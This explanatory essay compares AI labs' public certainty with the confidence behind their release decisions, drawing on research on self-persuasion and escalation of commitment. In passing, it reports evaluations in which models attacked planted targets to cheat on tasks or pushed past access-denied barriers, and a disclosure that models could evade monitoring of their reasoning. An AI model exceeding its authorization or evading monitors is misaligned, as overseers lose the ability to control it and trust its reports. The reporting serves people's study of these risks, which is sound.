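# Rhetorical confidence and decision confidence in AI research organizations

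## What is the difference between the confidence a lab expresses and the confidence it acts on?

The most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Meta (the owner of Facebook). These companies are known in the field as labs, though they also sell products. Labs argue in public about what AI will do, how dangerous it is and who should control it, often sounding more certain than the evidence allows. Their audiences include customers, investors, governments and possible recruits. Labs also have to decide what to train, what to release and which safeguards to require. Overstating a probability can help a lab persuade its audience, but relying on the overstated figure makes the lab's decisions worse.

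Rhetorical confidence is the certainty a person or organization expresses when arguing a case to an outside audience. Decision confidence is the probability people rely on when they choose what to build, release or restrict. Carry-over happens when public certainty changes beliefs or choices inside the organization. Similarity between the two kinds of confidence doesn't by itself count as carry-over, because a lab can sound sure and act sure for the same good reason.

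### One launch, two statements

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it described on the launch page (*GPT-6 Astra*) as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "Aligned" roughly means that the model does what its makers and users intend. As support, OpenAI cited a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

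Labs usually publish a system card, a long document about tests and safeguards, with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what appears to be the same test. Testers took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted an extra target in the test equipment, so that a model could cheat by attacking it. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. But OpenAI adds that a zero rate "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real use, because the test covered only two planted services in unusually hard exercises. In another test, mostly of low-stakes situations, Astra tried to get around a barrier such as an access-denied error in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

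The two statements are consistent, because "most aligned" is a ranking, and a model can rank first and still push past one barrier in five. But someone who read only the launch page would think Astra more likely to stay within bounds than someone who read the card would.

The contrast is only partial. OpenAI expanded the card's account of these limits on 9 September, six days after launch. Its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), includes the claim of better alignment but not these limits. In the same summary, however, OpenAI disclosed that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, which a company intent only on sounding certain would not volunteer. The card is also a public document, and OpenAI describes the card's safeguards section as a summary of an internal report that informed the leadership's judgement that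 the safeguards were sufficient for launch. Any written record of decision confidence is in that internal report.

On launch day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the bolder claim to reporters that Astra qualifies as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems generally smarter than humans. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI, and *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI as saying that it "meaningfully approximates" AGI. So one lab can express several degrees of certainty about the same claim on the same day, depending on who speaks. But the AGI claim is a poor test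 of whether a lab acts on the confidence it expresses, because OpenAI's published safety rules depend on specific dangerous abilities and not on whether a model counts as AGI.

### Why Galef's distinction is a different one

Julia Galef, who wrote *The Scout Mindset*, a book on reasoning, also divides confidence in two. In Clearer Thinking's interview *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), she defines epistemic confidence as how certain a person is of a belief, and social confidence as self-assurance, which shows in tone, posture, ease and a readiness to take charge. Her main example is Jeff Bezos, who gave Amazon about a 30% chance of success and told early investors that it would probably fail. They invested anyway, and afterwards talked about his energy and his command of the market.

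In an article for NBC Bay Area, Galef cites a 2012 study in which researchers filmed students working in small groups and asked other people to rate how capable each student seemed. The ratings depended on how much students took part and how relaxed they looked, and hardly at all on how sure they said they were of their estimates.

Galef distinguishes what people believe (epistemic confidence) from how they come across (social confidence). Rhetorical and decision confidence are both epistemic, since each is a degree of certainty about a claim, while social confidence involves no probability. Bezos had a great deal of social confidence but, on Galef's account, told investors the same odds he believed, so there was no gap between his rhetorical and decision confidence. A nervous engineer reading out a prepared statement that a model is certainly safe would have little social confidence but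 a lot of rhetorical confidence.

Her evidence does bear on whether labs need inflated claims. If listeners judge competence by manner, a lab could state honest odds without seeming much less competent. But her evidence comes from students in a room, and it may not apply to a regulator reading a written claim, who has no posture to judge.

Galef also borrows an analogy from the evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban that fits a lab more closely. A company's press secretary says whatever is flattering and plausible enough to get away with, while its board of directors makes choices that can ruin the company. Kurzban used the analogy to describe a single mind, but a lab actually has both jobs, and sometimes the same people do them.

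### Calibration and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and the same holds for the other probabilities they state. Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* includes a calibration self-test. In reading notes with the same title, Matuschak recorded being right 67% of the time when 75% sure, and every time when 85% or 95% sure. That is slight overconfidence at 75% and underconfidence at the two higher levels, though on a short test much of it could be luck.

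The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave every event a 90% chance scores 0.25, and one who gave every event a 70% chance scores 0.21.

- At 90%, the seven that happen cost 0.1² = 0.01 each and the three that don't cost 0.9² = 0.81 each. The total is 2.50, for a score of 0.25.
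- At 70%, the seven cost 0.3² = 0.09 each and the three cost 0.7² = 0.49 each. The total is 2.10, for a score of 0.21.

Someone who said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, so the 90% forecaster's certainty was worth no more than a shrug. In general, a person who gives the same probability p to every event, when a fraction f of them happen, scores f(1 − f) + (p − f)². Here f(1 − f) is 0.21, the price of not knowing which seven events would happen. The 90% forecaster pays (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 on top, purely for overconfidence. (Calibration isn't everything. Someone who could pick out the seven in advance, and gave them 100% and the rest 0%, would score zero.)

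### When an error in the probability changes the decision

Under the simplest rule, a lab releases a model if p × L is less than B, where p is the probability that release causes serious harm, L is the size of that harm, and B is the benefit of releasing. The cut-off for p is therefore B/L. With B = 1 and L = 20, the lab releases the model if p is below 5%.

Now let public optimism carry over, so that the people deciding use half of the honest estimate.

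| Honest p | Expected harm (p × 20) | Right choice | Choice with p halved | Net loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | release | release | none |
| 6% | 1.2 | hold | release | 0.2 |
| 9% | 1.8 | hold | release | 0.8 |
| 40% | 8.0 | hold | hold | none |

Halving the estimate changes the decision only when the honest figure lies between 5% and 10%. Misplaced certainty is therefore most likely to change the decision near the cut-off, while a lab far from it can fool itself quite badly and still choose correctly. But a wrong decision right at the cut-off does little damage, because the benefit and the expected harm nearly cancel. A distortion does more damage when it is big enough to move a distant estimate across the cut-off. Cutting 20% to 4% would lead to a net loss of 3, three times the whole benefit of release. Exaggerated alarm also does damage. A lab that doubles an honest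 3% to 6% holds back a model worth releasing and gives up a net benefit of 0.4.

Labs can't easily correct such errors through experience. If ten releases each carry a 6% chance of serious harm, the chance that none of them causes any is about 54%. At 3% each, it is about 74%. Ten releases without serious harm are therefore weak evidence about whether the lab should have been releasing at all. Forecasters who said 3% and 6% would also have nearly the same Brier score over those releases.

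The rule is crude in other ways. A lab that counts only the tenth of L it would bear itself has a cut-off of 50%, however well calibrated it is. Labs also have options between yes and no. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations, and Constantin reported that the version planned for paying subscribers would have extra cybersecurity guardrails.

In practice, labs don't publish values for p, L and B. Several have instead adopted frontier safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Many rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a given capability, certain safeguards will be in place first. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. For example, a model meets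 one of the two conditions for OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal.

Even with a threshold, people have to judge how likely it is that a model has reached it. When OpenAI first announced test results at this level, it said "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A lab that acts once it can't rule out a danger acts at a much lower probability than one that waits for proof. Either decision still depends on how sure people feel, which could be affected by the certainty they express in public.

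### How public certainty could reach a decision

There are at least four routes, and they work on different parts of the release rule.

- The speaker comes to believe the claim. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and experiments with debaters have tested it. The estimate p itself moves.
- Reversing becomes costly. Executives who have staked their names on a model may press on to avoid the embarrassment of holding it back, even while privately thinking it risky. Here p stays honest and the people deciding stop following it. Putting more into a failing course for this sort of reason is escalation of commitment.
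- Staff stop reporting contrary evidence. Nobody at the top deceives themselves; they form a fair estimate from evidence that other people have already filtered.
- Outsiders hold the lab to what it said. Customers, regulators, courts and the lab's own employees can all demand that conduct match the claim. This can make a lab more careful, if what it proclaimed was a safeguard.

Two rival explanations fit many of the same facts. Suppose a lab declares its model safe and then releases it. Its leaders may have believed, on good evidence or bad, that the model was safe, and this belief led them both to say so and to release it. In that case, they would have released it even if they had said nothing. Alternatively, commercial pressure may have produced both the statement and the release, since money at stake makes confident marketing attractive and also raises B. If B rises from 1 to 2, the cut-off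 rises from 5% to 10%, and a lab with an honest estimate of 8% goes ahead. From outside, this lab looks the same as one with B = 1 that persuaded itself to lower its estimate from 8% to 4%.

OpenAI's leaders had already judged Astra's safeguards sufficient when the company called it the world's most aligned model on launch day, so that claim can't have caused the judgement. Earlier statements might have, and the claim might affect how OpenAI judges its next model. Strong evidence would be private estimates from before and after a public claim, with no new test results in between, but outsiders almost never get that.

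### What outsiders can see

System cards are the most regular source. The lab chooses what goes into them and publishes them once it has decided to release a model, so they lean towards reasons for release, and an unreleased model may never get a card. Labs also revise the cards. Besides the changes of 9 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

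In risk reports, labs go further and argue whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In its report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the overall risk from sabotage by the model at "very low but not negligible". That is more candid than a slogan, but it gives no number to compare with a cut-off. Anthropic also removed some text from the public version. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for such cuts. It also stated that its safety policy did not yet depend on the report, so no required decision was based on the confidence expressed there.

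Outside reviewers can show what a lab's stated confidence is based on. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR found that this judgement rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. Such a survey is probably closer to decision confidence than anything on a launch page, though it reflects the confidence of only 16 people, all of them employees. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was more critical, complaining that Anthropic conceded several objections in the August 2026 edition of the report but did not change its conclusions.

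Insiders' accounts describe conversations that no lab would publish, but they come disproportionately from people who left or fell out with the leadership, and contented insiders have less reason to talk. For example, at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former members of a board that had clashed with chief executive Sam Altman testified under oath about what they saw as his lack of honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

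The same trial brought out private documents. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its origins as a nonprofit. KTVU's *Live updates* recounted that over three weeks the court heard about text messages, emails and Brockman's private journal. A journal is better evidence of belief than a press release because people write it without an audience in mind, but in a trial, opposing lawyers choose which entries to show. Xu Yuan (2026) reported in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Musk's lawyer highlighted the entries in which Brockman had reservations about becoming a for-profit company, and that Brockman defended them on the stand. The verdict didn't settle what the documents meant. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on the merits, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion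 lawsuit against OpenAI*. Because the case was about corporate structure, neither side had much reason to show the jury anyone's private estimate of how dangerous a model was.

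## Does arguing a case in public change what the speaker believes?

People who have to argue for a position tend to believe it more afterward, even when they were assigned their side at random. The effect is modest in the best evidence from outside the laboratory, where 15 minutes of preparation moved each side by three or four percentage points.

These studies use random assignment to rule out the possibility that the belief led to the statement. Suppose organizers draw lots to decide who argues for or against a claim. If the two groups then disagree about facts they had agreed on beforehand, the assignment must have caused the disagreement.

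### Debaters who didn't choose their side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used four international debating competitions in this way, two in person and two online. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, including one on breaking up big technology companies and another on funding geoengineering. In each round, organizers announced a motion, randomly assigned teams to sides and gave them 15 minutes to prepare without research. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked the debaters about three things.

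- **Facts.** Debaters gave the probability that a factual claim useful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, the claim was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw the Schengen Area as a net disadvantage for the UK.
- **Strength of the case.** Debaters gave the probability that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. Their own debate didn't count, so faith in their own speaking skills shouldn't have affected the answer.
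- **Charity.** Debaters split up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one aligned with a side of the motion.

Debaters could win a cash prize for their answers to the two probability questions. Their chance of winning was one minus the Brier score of their answer, so in theory, anyone who wanted the money did best by stating their real belief.

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, future opponents gave the same answers on average. After preparing for 15 minutes, they were 7.2 points apart on facts and 5.9 points apart on the strength of the case. In the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues also put the factual questions to the adjudicators, who had no side to argue. The adjudicators' average fell between those of the two sides, so both sides had probably moved. There was no clear effect on charitable giving before the debates, and only a small one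 afterwards.

After the debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side, the gap was still 5.1 points on facts and, in the online tournaments, 7.9 points on the strength of the case. Neither gap had changed by a statistically significant amount, though the study could have missed a modest narrowing. The average number of opposing arguments the debaters could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5, so they had been listening. Schwardmann and colleagues still found a gap of about 4 points on facts on the second day of the online tournaments, after the debaters had argued other motions. Excluding debaters who guessed what the research was about barely changed the results.

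Raising the prize for some questions from 5 to 50 euros didn't clearly help either. The gap on facts stayed at about 8 points. The gap on the strength of the case fell from 9 points to 5, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Fifty euros is also tiny compared with the stakes of releasing an AI model.

The prize also shows what the bias cost. Debaters had about a 65% chance of winning, compared with 69% for adjudicators, which corresponds to Brier scores of roughly 0.35 and 0.31. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, for a score of 0.25. So the adjudicators were already too sure of themselves without having a side, and the debaters were worse. (Some of the difference may reflect the adjudicators' greater experience.)

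Experience seemed to reduce the bias only on questions of fact. Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed a gap of about 4 points on facts, compared with 10 for the others, but both groups showed a gap of about 6 on the strength of the case. The bias seems to persist even though people in debating know about it. Adjudicators, many of them experienced debaters, predicted a gap of 10.5 points on facts in the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8.

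### Why preparation alone is enough

One explanation is that people persuade themselves by accident. They look for arguments on one side, so they find more of those, and then they fail to allow for how one-sided their search was. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters listed, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. They estimated that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in debaters' beliefs about the strength of the case, but only 14% of the shift in their beliefs about facts. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that nothing else affected both the lists and the beliefs.

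The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed a more strategic explanation, that people deceive themselves because sincere speakers are more convincing. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this with 688 people who had taken an intelligence test. Half of them learned that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. In the first experiment, the people expecting to persuade put their chance of being in the top half of their group at 62%, compared with 58% for the rest. The difference was no longer statistically significant when one unusually modest participant was excluded, but the second experiment found a larger difference, about 6 points.

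The researchers then gave some participants feedback that was partly random, which made some of them more confident for no good reason. These people convinced their interviewers more often. About half of the benefit seemed to come from the probability they stated and half from their manner. Galef's suggestion that speakers lose little by stating honest odds therefore seems somewhat optimistic, at least where the audience can't check the claim. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that favoured good news.

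The two explanations predict that self-persuasion will affect different people in a lab. If it is a by-product of searching for arguments, it should mostly affect the people who draft the case. If it is strategic, it could affect anyone who expects to face a sceptical audience, even before they start drafting.

### What survived replication

The best-known early experiment is in Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students at Stanford spent an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Later, on a scale from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable), students paid $1 rated the tasks +1.35 on average, those paid $20 rated them −0.05, and those who had not described the tasks to anyone rated them −0.45.

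Festinger explained this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. He argued that $20 was a good enough reason to say something false but $1 wasn't, so the students paid $1 eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been enjoyable. But each group had only 20 students, and the researchers had discarded the data from 11 others, seven of them in the $1 group. Two of those seven had told the next participant the truth. Dropping people who refuse to go along tends to inflate the effect, because they are probably the least likely to change their minds.

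In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories to test this line of research. They repeated a 1983 essay experiment rather than the peg task. Most participants wrote arguments for a policy they disliked, usually higher tuition fees at their own university, and the rest wrote about something neutral. Some of the essay writers were reminded that they were free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that this group should change their views most, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

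The reminder made no difference, but writing the arguments moved people towards the policy by about 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, which allows comparisons between studies that use different scales.) The writers still disliked the policy, rating it 2.6 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.1 for people who wrote about something else. The results supported the simple claim that arguing for something moves people towards it, but counted against the best-known theory of when this happens.

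Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of people negotiate a settlement in a mock legal dispute. Some learned which party they would represent before reading the case materials, and others afterwards. Knowing the role first pushed the two parties' views of a fair settlement and their predictions of the judge's award about one standard deviation further apart. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found effects about half as large. They counted the replication as a success, although their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect of role knowledge on how often people settled.

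Everyone in this experiment read the same file, but people who already knew their side seem to have read it differently. This matters for AI labs because staff usually know what their company has been saying about a model's safety before they read the latest test results.

More recently, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had people argue against their own view on divisive political issues. Participants' stated positions moved by 0.5 standard deviations after a debate and 0.9 after a writing exercise, and some of the change remained two to six weeks later. The difference between the two figures means little because the writing sessions came after the debate sessions, without random assignment between them. Participants' positions also had more room to move than those of someone defending what they already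 believe, and participants earned nothing for stating their positions accurately.

### Why the debaters moved less

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier laboratory papers. The average effect across their own three measures was 0.18 standard deviations, about 21% of the laboratory average of 0.87.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Effect (standard deviations) |
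|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | Learning one's role before or after reading the case | 0.93 to 1.09 |
| Hippel and Hoeppner | The same | 0.39 to 0.65 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele | Expecting to persuade others, or not | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues | Persuading others in writing, or unaware of the task | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues, facts | Arguing for or against | 0.26 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues, strength of case | Arguing for or against | 0.23 |
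| Schwardmann and colleagues, charity | Arguing for or against | 0.05 |

Part of the shortfall comes from including the charity question in the average. On factual questions alone, the debaters' effect was about 30% of the laboratory average. The laboratory experiments also vary, and two with effects above 1.1 raise their average. In those two, financial advisers had a reason to recommend a particular product.

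The debating researchers suggest that effects are larger in the laboratory because journals prefer to publish large effects, and because laboratory scientists choose and pilot cases that leave plenty of room for bias. Both explanations seem likely. Topics certainly matter, since the gap on facts for a motion about private military companies was more than three times the average. Replication has narrowed the difference only slightly so far. Replacing the original figures with Hippel and Hoeppner's lowers the laboratory average from 0.87 to 0.76, though nobody had exactly repeated the other six papers when the researchers made the comparison.

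Debaters also know that their side was drawn at random. In some experiments, by contrast, a participant could reasonably think that the researcher chose a position because it had merit, and so become more confident without any self-persuasion. A lab employee whose boss asks them to defend a claim could make the same inference.

In another respect, the 21% figure may understate how well debaters resist their own arguments. Their gap is the distance between two opposed sides, so each side moved by only about half of it. The intelligence-test experiment instead compared persuaders with people who had nothing to argue, so the whole effect is movement by the persuaders. The mock legal disputes, like the debates, compared two opposed sides. Because the laboratory average mixes one-sided shifts with two-sided gaps, the ratio is only approximate.

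### Lawyers and salespeople

Lawyers are more like an AI lab's spokespeople than students in experiments are, because advocacy is their job. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) randomly assigned 468 US law students to the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case. The students tended to favour their own side when predicting the court's decision and when judging what would be fair. The bias was stronger in students who disliked ambiguity.

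The same article reviews earlier work on practising lawyers. In about 2,000 Californian civil trials, 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down a settlement offer better than the result they got in court. These mistakes cost defendants an average of $1.14 million, compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs. A lawyer's years of experience made no difference to the error rate.

The trial data are weaker evidence of self-persuasion than they seem, because cases with realistic lawyers on both sides tend to settle, which leaves a disproportionate share of optimists at trial. Clients also have a say in whether to accept an offer. The randomized experiments with law students provide clearer evidence of causation, while the trial data suggest that lawyers can remain overconfident even after long experience with real cases.

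Schwardmann and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, where advisers put their own money into the same underperforming funds they earn commission for selling. This suggests that the advisers sincerely believe in the funds, since otherwise they would have invested elsewhere. But people who already believe in a product may be more likely to take a job selling it, and Schwardmann and colleagues say that applying their own results to sellers is partly speculation.

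### Would a shift this size change a release decision?

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab should hold a model back if the chance of serious harm is above 5%, and that the honest estimate is 8%. How far would a debater's bias move that estimate?

The debaters' answers on facts averaged not far from 50%. Probabilities near zero have less room to move, so it makes sense to convert the gap into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A gap of 7.2 points centred on 50% is about 0.29 in log-odds, or 0.14 for each side. Subtracting 0.14 from the log-odds of 8%, which are −2.44, lowers the probability to 7.0%, and the lab still holds the model.

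A laboratory-sized effect would be more serious, but how much more depends on which debating result is the yardstick.

| Size of the effect | Shift in log-odds | An honest 8% becomes | Honest risks the lab would wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters, on facts | 0.14 | 7.0% | 5.0% to 5.7% |
| Laboratory average, scaled up from the debaters' facts alone | 0.47 | 5.2% | 5.0% to 7.8% |
| Laboratory average, scaled up from all three debating measures | 0.69 | 4.2% | 5.0% to 9.5% |

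The 8% estimate falls below the cut-off only in the last row, which is also the least defensible because it multiplies a gap on facts by a ratio that includes the charity question. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and there even an effect as large as the one in the laboratory leaves the estimate slightly too high to release the model.

The result also depends on using log-odds. Subtracting 3.6 percentage points from 8% would give 4.4%, and the lab would release the model. Log-odds are probably better, since subtracting points would turn an honest estimate of 3% into a negative probability, but these experiments didn't test risks this small.

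Small shifts can also add up. Suppose the lab reached 8% by multiplying three probabilities of about 43% each: that the model has a dangerous ability, that someone tries to misuse it, and that the safeguards fail. If optimism lowers each one by the debaters' 0.14 in log-odds, the product is 6.2%, whereas shifting only the final estimate by 0.14 would give 7.0%. A lab that has been warning the public about danger would instead overestimate risk. A single shift of the same size would lead it to hold back models whose risk it would otherwise have put between 4.4% and 5%.

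### From debaters to AI labs

No known experiment like this has been run on the staff of an AI lab. Applying the results to labs means guessing how the differences between a debater and a lab spokesperson would change the effect, and some of those differences might strengthen it while others might weaken it.

Spokespeople mostly choose their side. Many join a lab because they already agree with it, so arguing its case should change their minds less. Their prior agreement also makes the effect harder to detect, because a confident spokesperson may already have been confident when hired. Having a choice probably doesn't itself make people shift more, since Vaidis and colleagues found no larger shift among people who were free to refuse.

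Arguing the same case for years should strengthen the effect. Debaters get a new motion every round and may argue the opposite side of a similar question a month later, so their bias has little time to build up. A lab's policy chief might make the same case to legislators for five years and collect better arguments for it each time. But the shift may level off after the first few speeches. Schwardmann and colleagues list the effect of long-run advocacy among the questions they couldn't answer.

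It's hard to say how pay changes the effect, but pay that depends on persuading others probably enlarges it. Festinger and Carlsmith found that a larger payment led to a smaller change of mind, so a well-paid spokesperson might think "I only say this because it's my job" and stay honest in private. But that payment was a flat fee for a single lie. Many people at labs own shares, and their pay depends on whether others are persuaded. This is closer to the commissions in the financial adviser experiments, where the effects were among the largest.

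Lab staff have far better information than a debater with 15 minutes to prepare and no internet access. This should shrink the effect of arguing on their beliefs wherever test results are clear. Better information will help less where results are unclear, as when Anthropic had to rely mainly on a staff survey. Experience wouldn't necessarily protect staff in those cases, since it didn't help debaters judge the strength of their own case.

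How people speak may matter too. Festinger and Carlsmith describe earlier experiments in which people who improvised a speech changed their minds more than people who read out a prepared one. A press officer reading an approved statement should therefore be less likely to be persuaded by their own words than an executive answering questions for an hour on a podcast.

The people who speak for a lab may not be the people who make its decisions, and this difference probably shrinks the effect most. If a communications team talks itself into believing that a model is safe, the release decision won't change unless the team's opinion reaches the people making it. This protection is weakest at the top of a lab, where the same few executives may give the interviews, improvise the answers, own shares and approve the release.

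## Do public commitments make organizations stick with bad decisions?

A public statement can affect a decision even if nobody comes to believe it, because people dislike reversing themselves in front of an audience. People in experiments sometimes stick with failing choices, but the evidence that publicity is the reason is weak. Timing seems to matter more, since people who take a position before thinking it through tend to spend the rest of their effort defending it.

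In the earlier example, with a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 20, a lab should release a model if the chance of harm is below 5%. If executives have publicly promised the model, and count the embarrassment of holding it back as a harm of 0.4, they will release it at any risk below 7%. But if they promised caution, the embarrassment comes from releasing the model, and the cut-off falls to 3%. A public promise can therefore make a lab too reckless or too careful, depending on what its leaders promised.

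### Sticking to a judgement under group pressure

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked 101 students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but in 12 of every 18 trials everyone else gave the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the others were three people working for the experimenters. In the anonymous version, partitions hid the students from one another, and lights on a panel showed what the others had supposedly answered. Each student did one series of 18 trials with the lines in view and another from memory, so a student could give the group's wrong answer up to 24 times.

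Some students wrote down their answer before they learned what the others thought. They used an erasable pad they wiped after every trial, an unsigned sheet they later threw away, or a signed sheet they handed to the experimenter. The table gives the average number of times students went along with the group's mistake.

| What the student wrote first | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
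| Answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 | not tested |
| Answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Answer on a signed sheet | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Students stuck to their answers much more with the signed sheet than with the erasable pad, but the signed sheet was both more public and more permanent, so this comparison doesn't show that being public made the difference. The unsigned sheet was just as permanent and supposedly private, and it worked at least as well as the signed one. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated anything in ink as public because somebody might see it. They may be right, but they didn't test this, and each group had only 11 to 13 students.

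Commitment also improved the students' answers here, because their first judgement was usually correct. Writing down an estimate can help people keep an honest figure when a confident boss disagrees, though it can also lead them to keep a mistaken one despite the evidence.

Another part of the experiment is at least as relevant to a company. Deutsch and Gerard told some anonymous students that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, these students averaged 12.47 errors, about twice as many as students with no shared prize. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

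### Putting more money into a failing choice

The line experiment involved no losses. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) is the classic study of what people do after a choice goes wrong. Some participants imagined being an executive who had to give $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. Others were told that somebody else had already made that choice. Both groups then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. When the chosen division had done badly, participants gave it far more of the new money if they had chosen it themselves.

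Staw's experiment nominally varied responsibility but not publicity. However, Staw also asked the responsible participants to write a short justification of their first choice, so they had argued for it as well as made it.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated Staw's experiment in Polish with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well, regardless of who had chosen them. The researchers had left out the written justification because Staw's hypothesis didn't mention it. Perhaps writing the justification produced the original effect, which would mean that arguing for a choice matters more than having made it. But the two studies also differed in language, country and decade, so this is only a guess.

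Other attempts have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues cite researchers who found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. More recently, the preregistered paper *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw.

In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of more than three decades of research, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) concluded that a strong threat to the decision-maker's ego is one of the most powerful causes of escalation, and linked this to the desire to save face. They also complained that researchers had neglected social causes in favor of project features and individual psychology. The research therefore hadn't clearly separated two motives that "saving face" covers, the wish to avoid looking foolish to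 other people and the wish to avoid feeling foolish.

Bad news weakens escalation, though it may not end it. In *Pride before the fall*, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017) gave 105 students three rounds of increasingly gloomy forecasts for an investment. Average willingness to continue, on a scale from 0 to 100%, fell from 76% to 36% and then to 27%. By the third round, the investment would lose money on average, so any willingness to continue was excessive.

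Persistence can last much longer in real organizations. Sleesman, describing a later review of the field, mentions an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade. Sleesman also identifies positivity as a consistent factor across very different settings. Researchers choose cases like the hospital because somebody persisted, so these cases show what escalation looks like but not how common it is.

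### Does an audience make it worse?

To isolate the effect of publicity, researchers have to hold responsibility constant and vary who is watching. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) report in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that an early experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) found that people put the most into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. That combination, familiar to chief executives, mixes being watched with being in danger of dismissal.

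In two later experiments, one with 108 students and one with 380 online workers, Ronay and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their decisions to other people, and let the rest decide privately. On average, this made no difference to escalation in either experiment. The researchers also measured participants' confidence with a general-knowledge quiz, adjusting for how many answers were right. More confident participants were keener to continue with a failing product if they expected to justify themselves, but there was no reliable link among those deciding privately.

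Ronay and colleagues proposed this pattern after their first two studies gave opposite results, and in the largest study the difference between public and private decisions was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). If the pattern is real, it is a problem for labs, whose leaders are probably more confident than average and constantly have to justify themselves.

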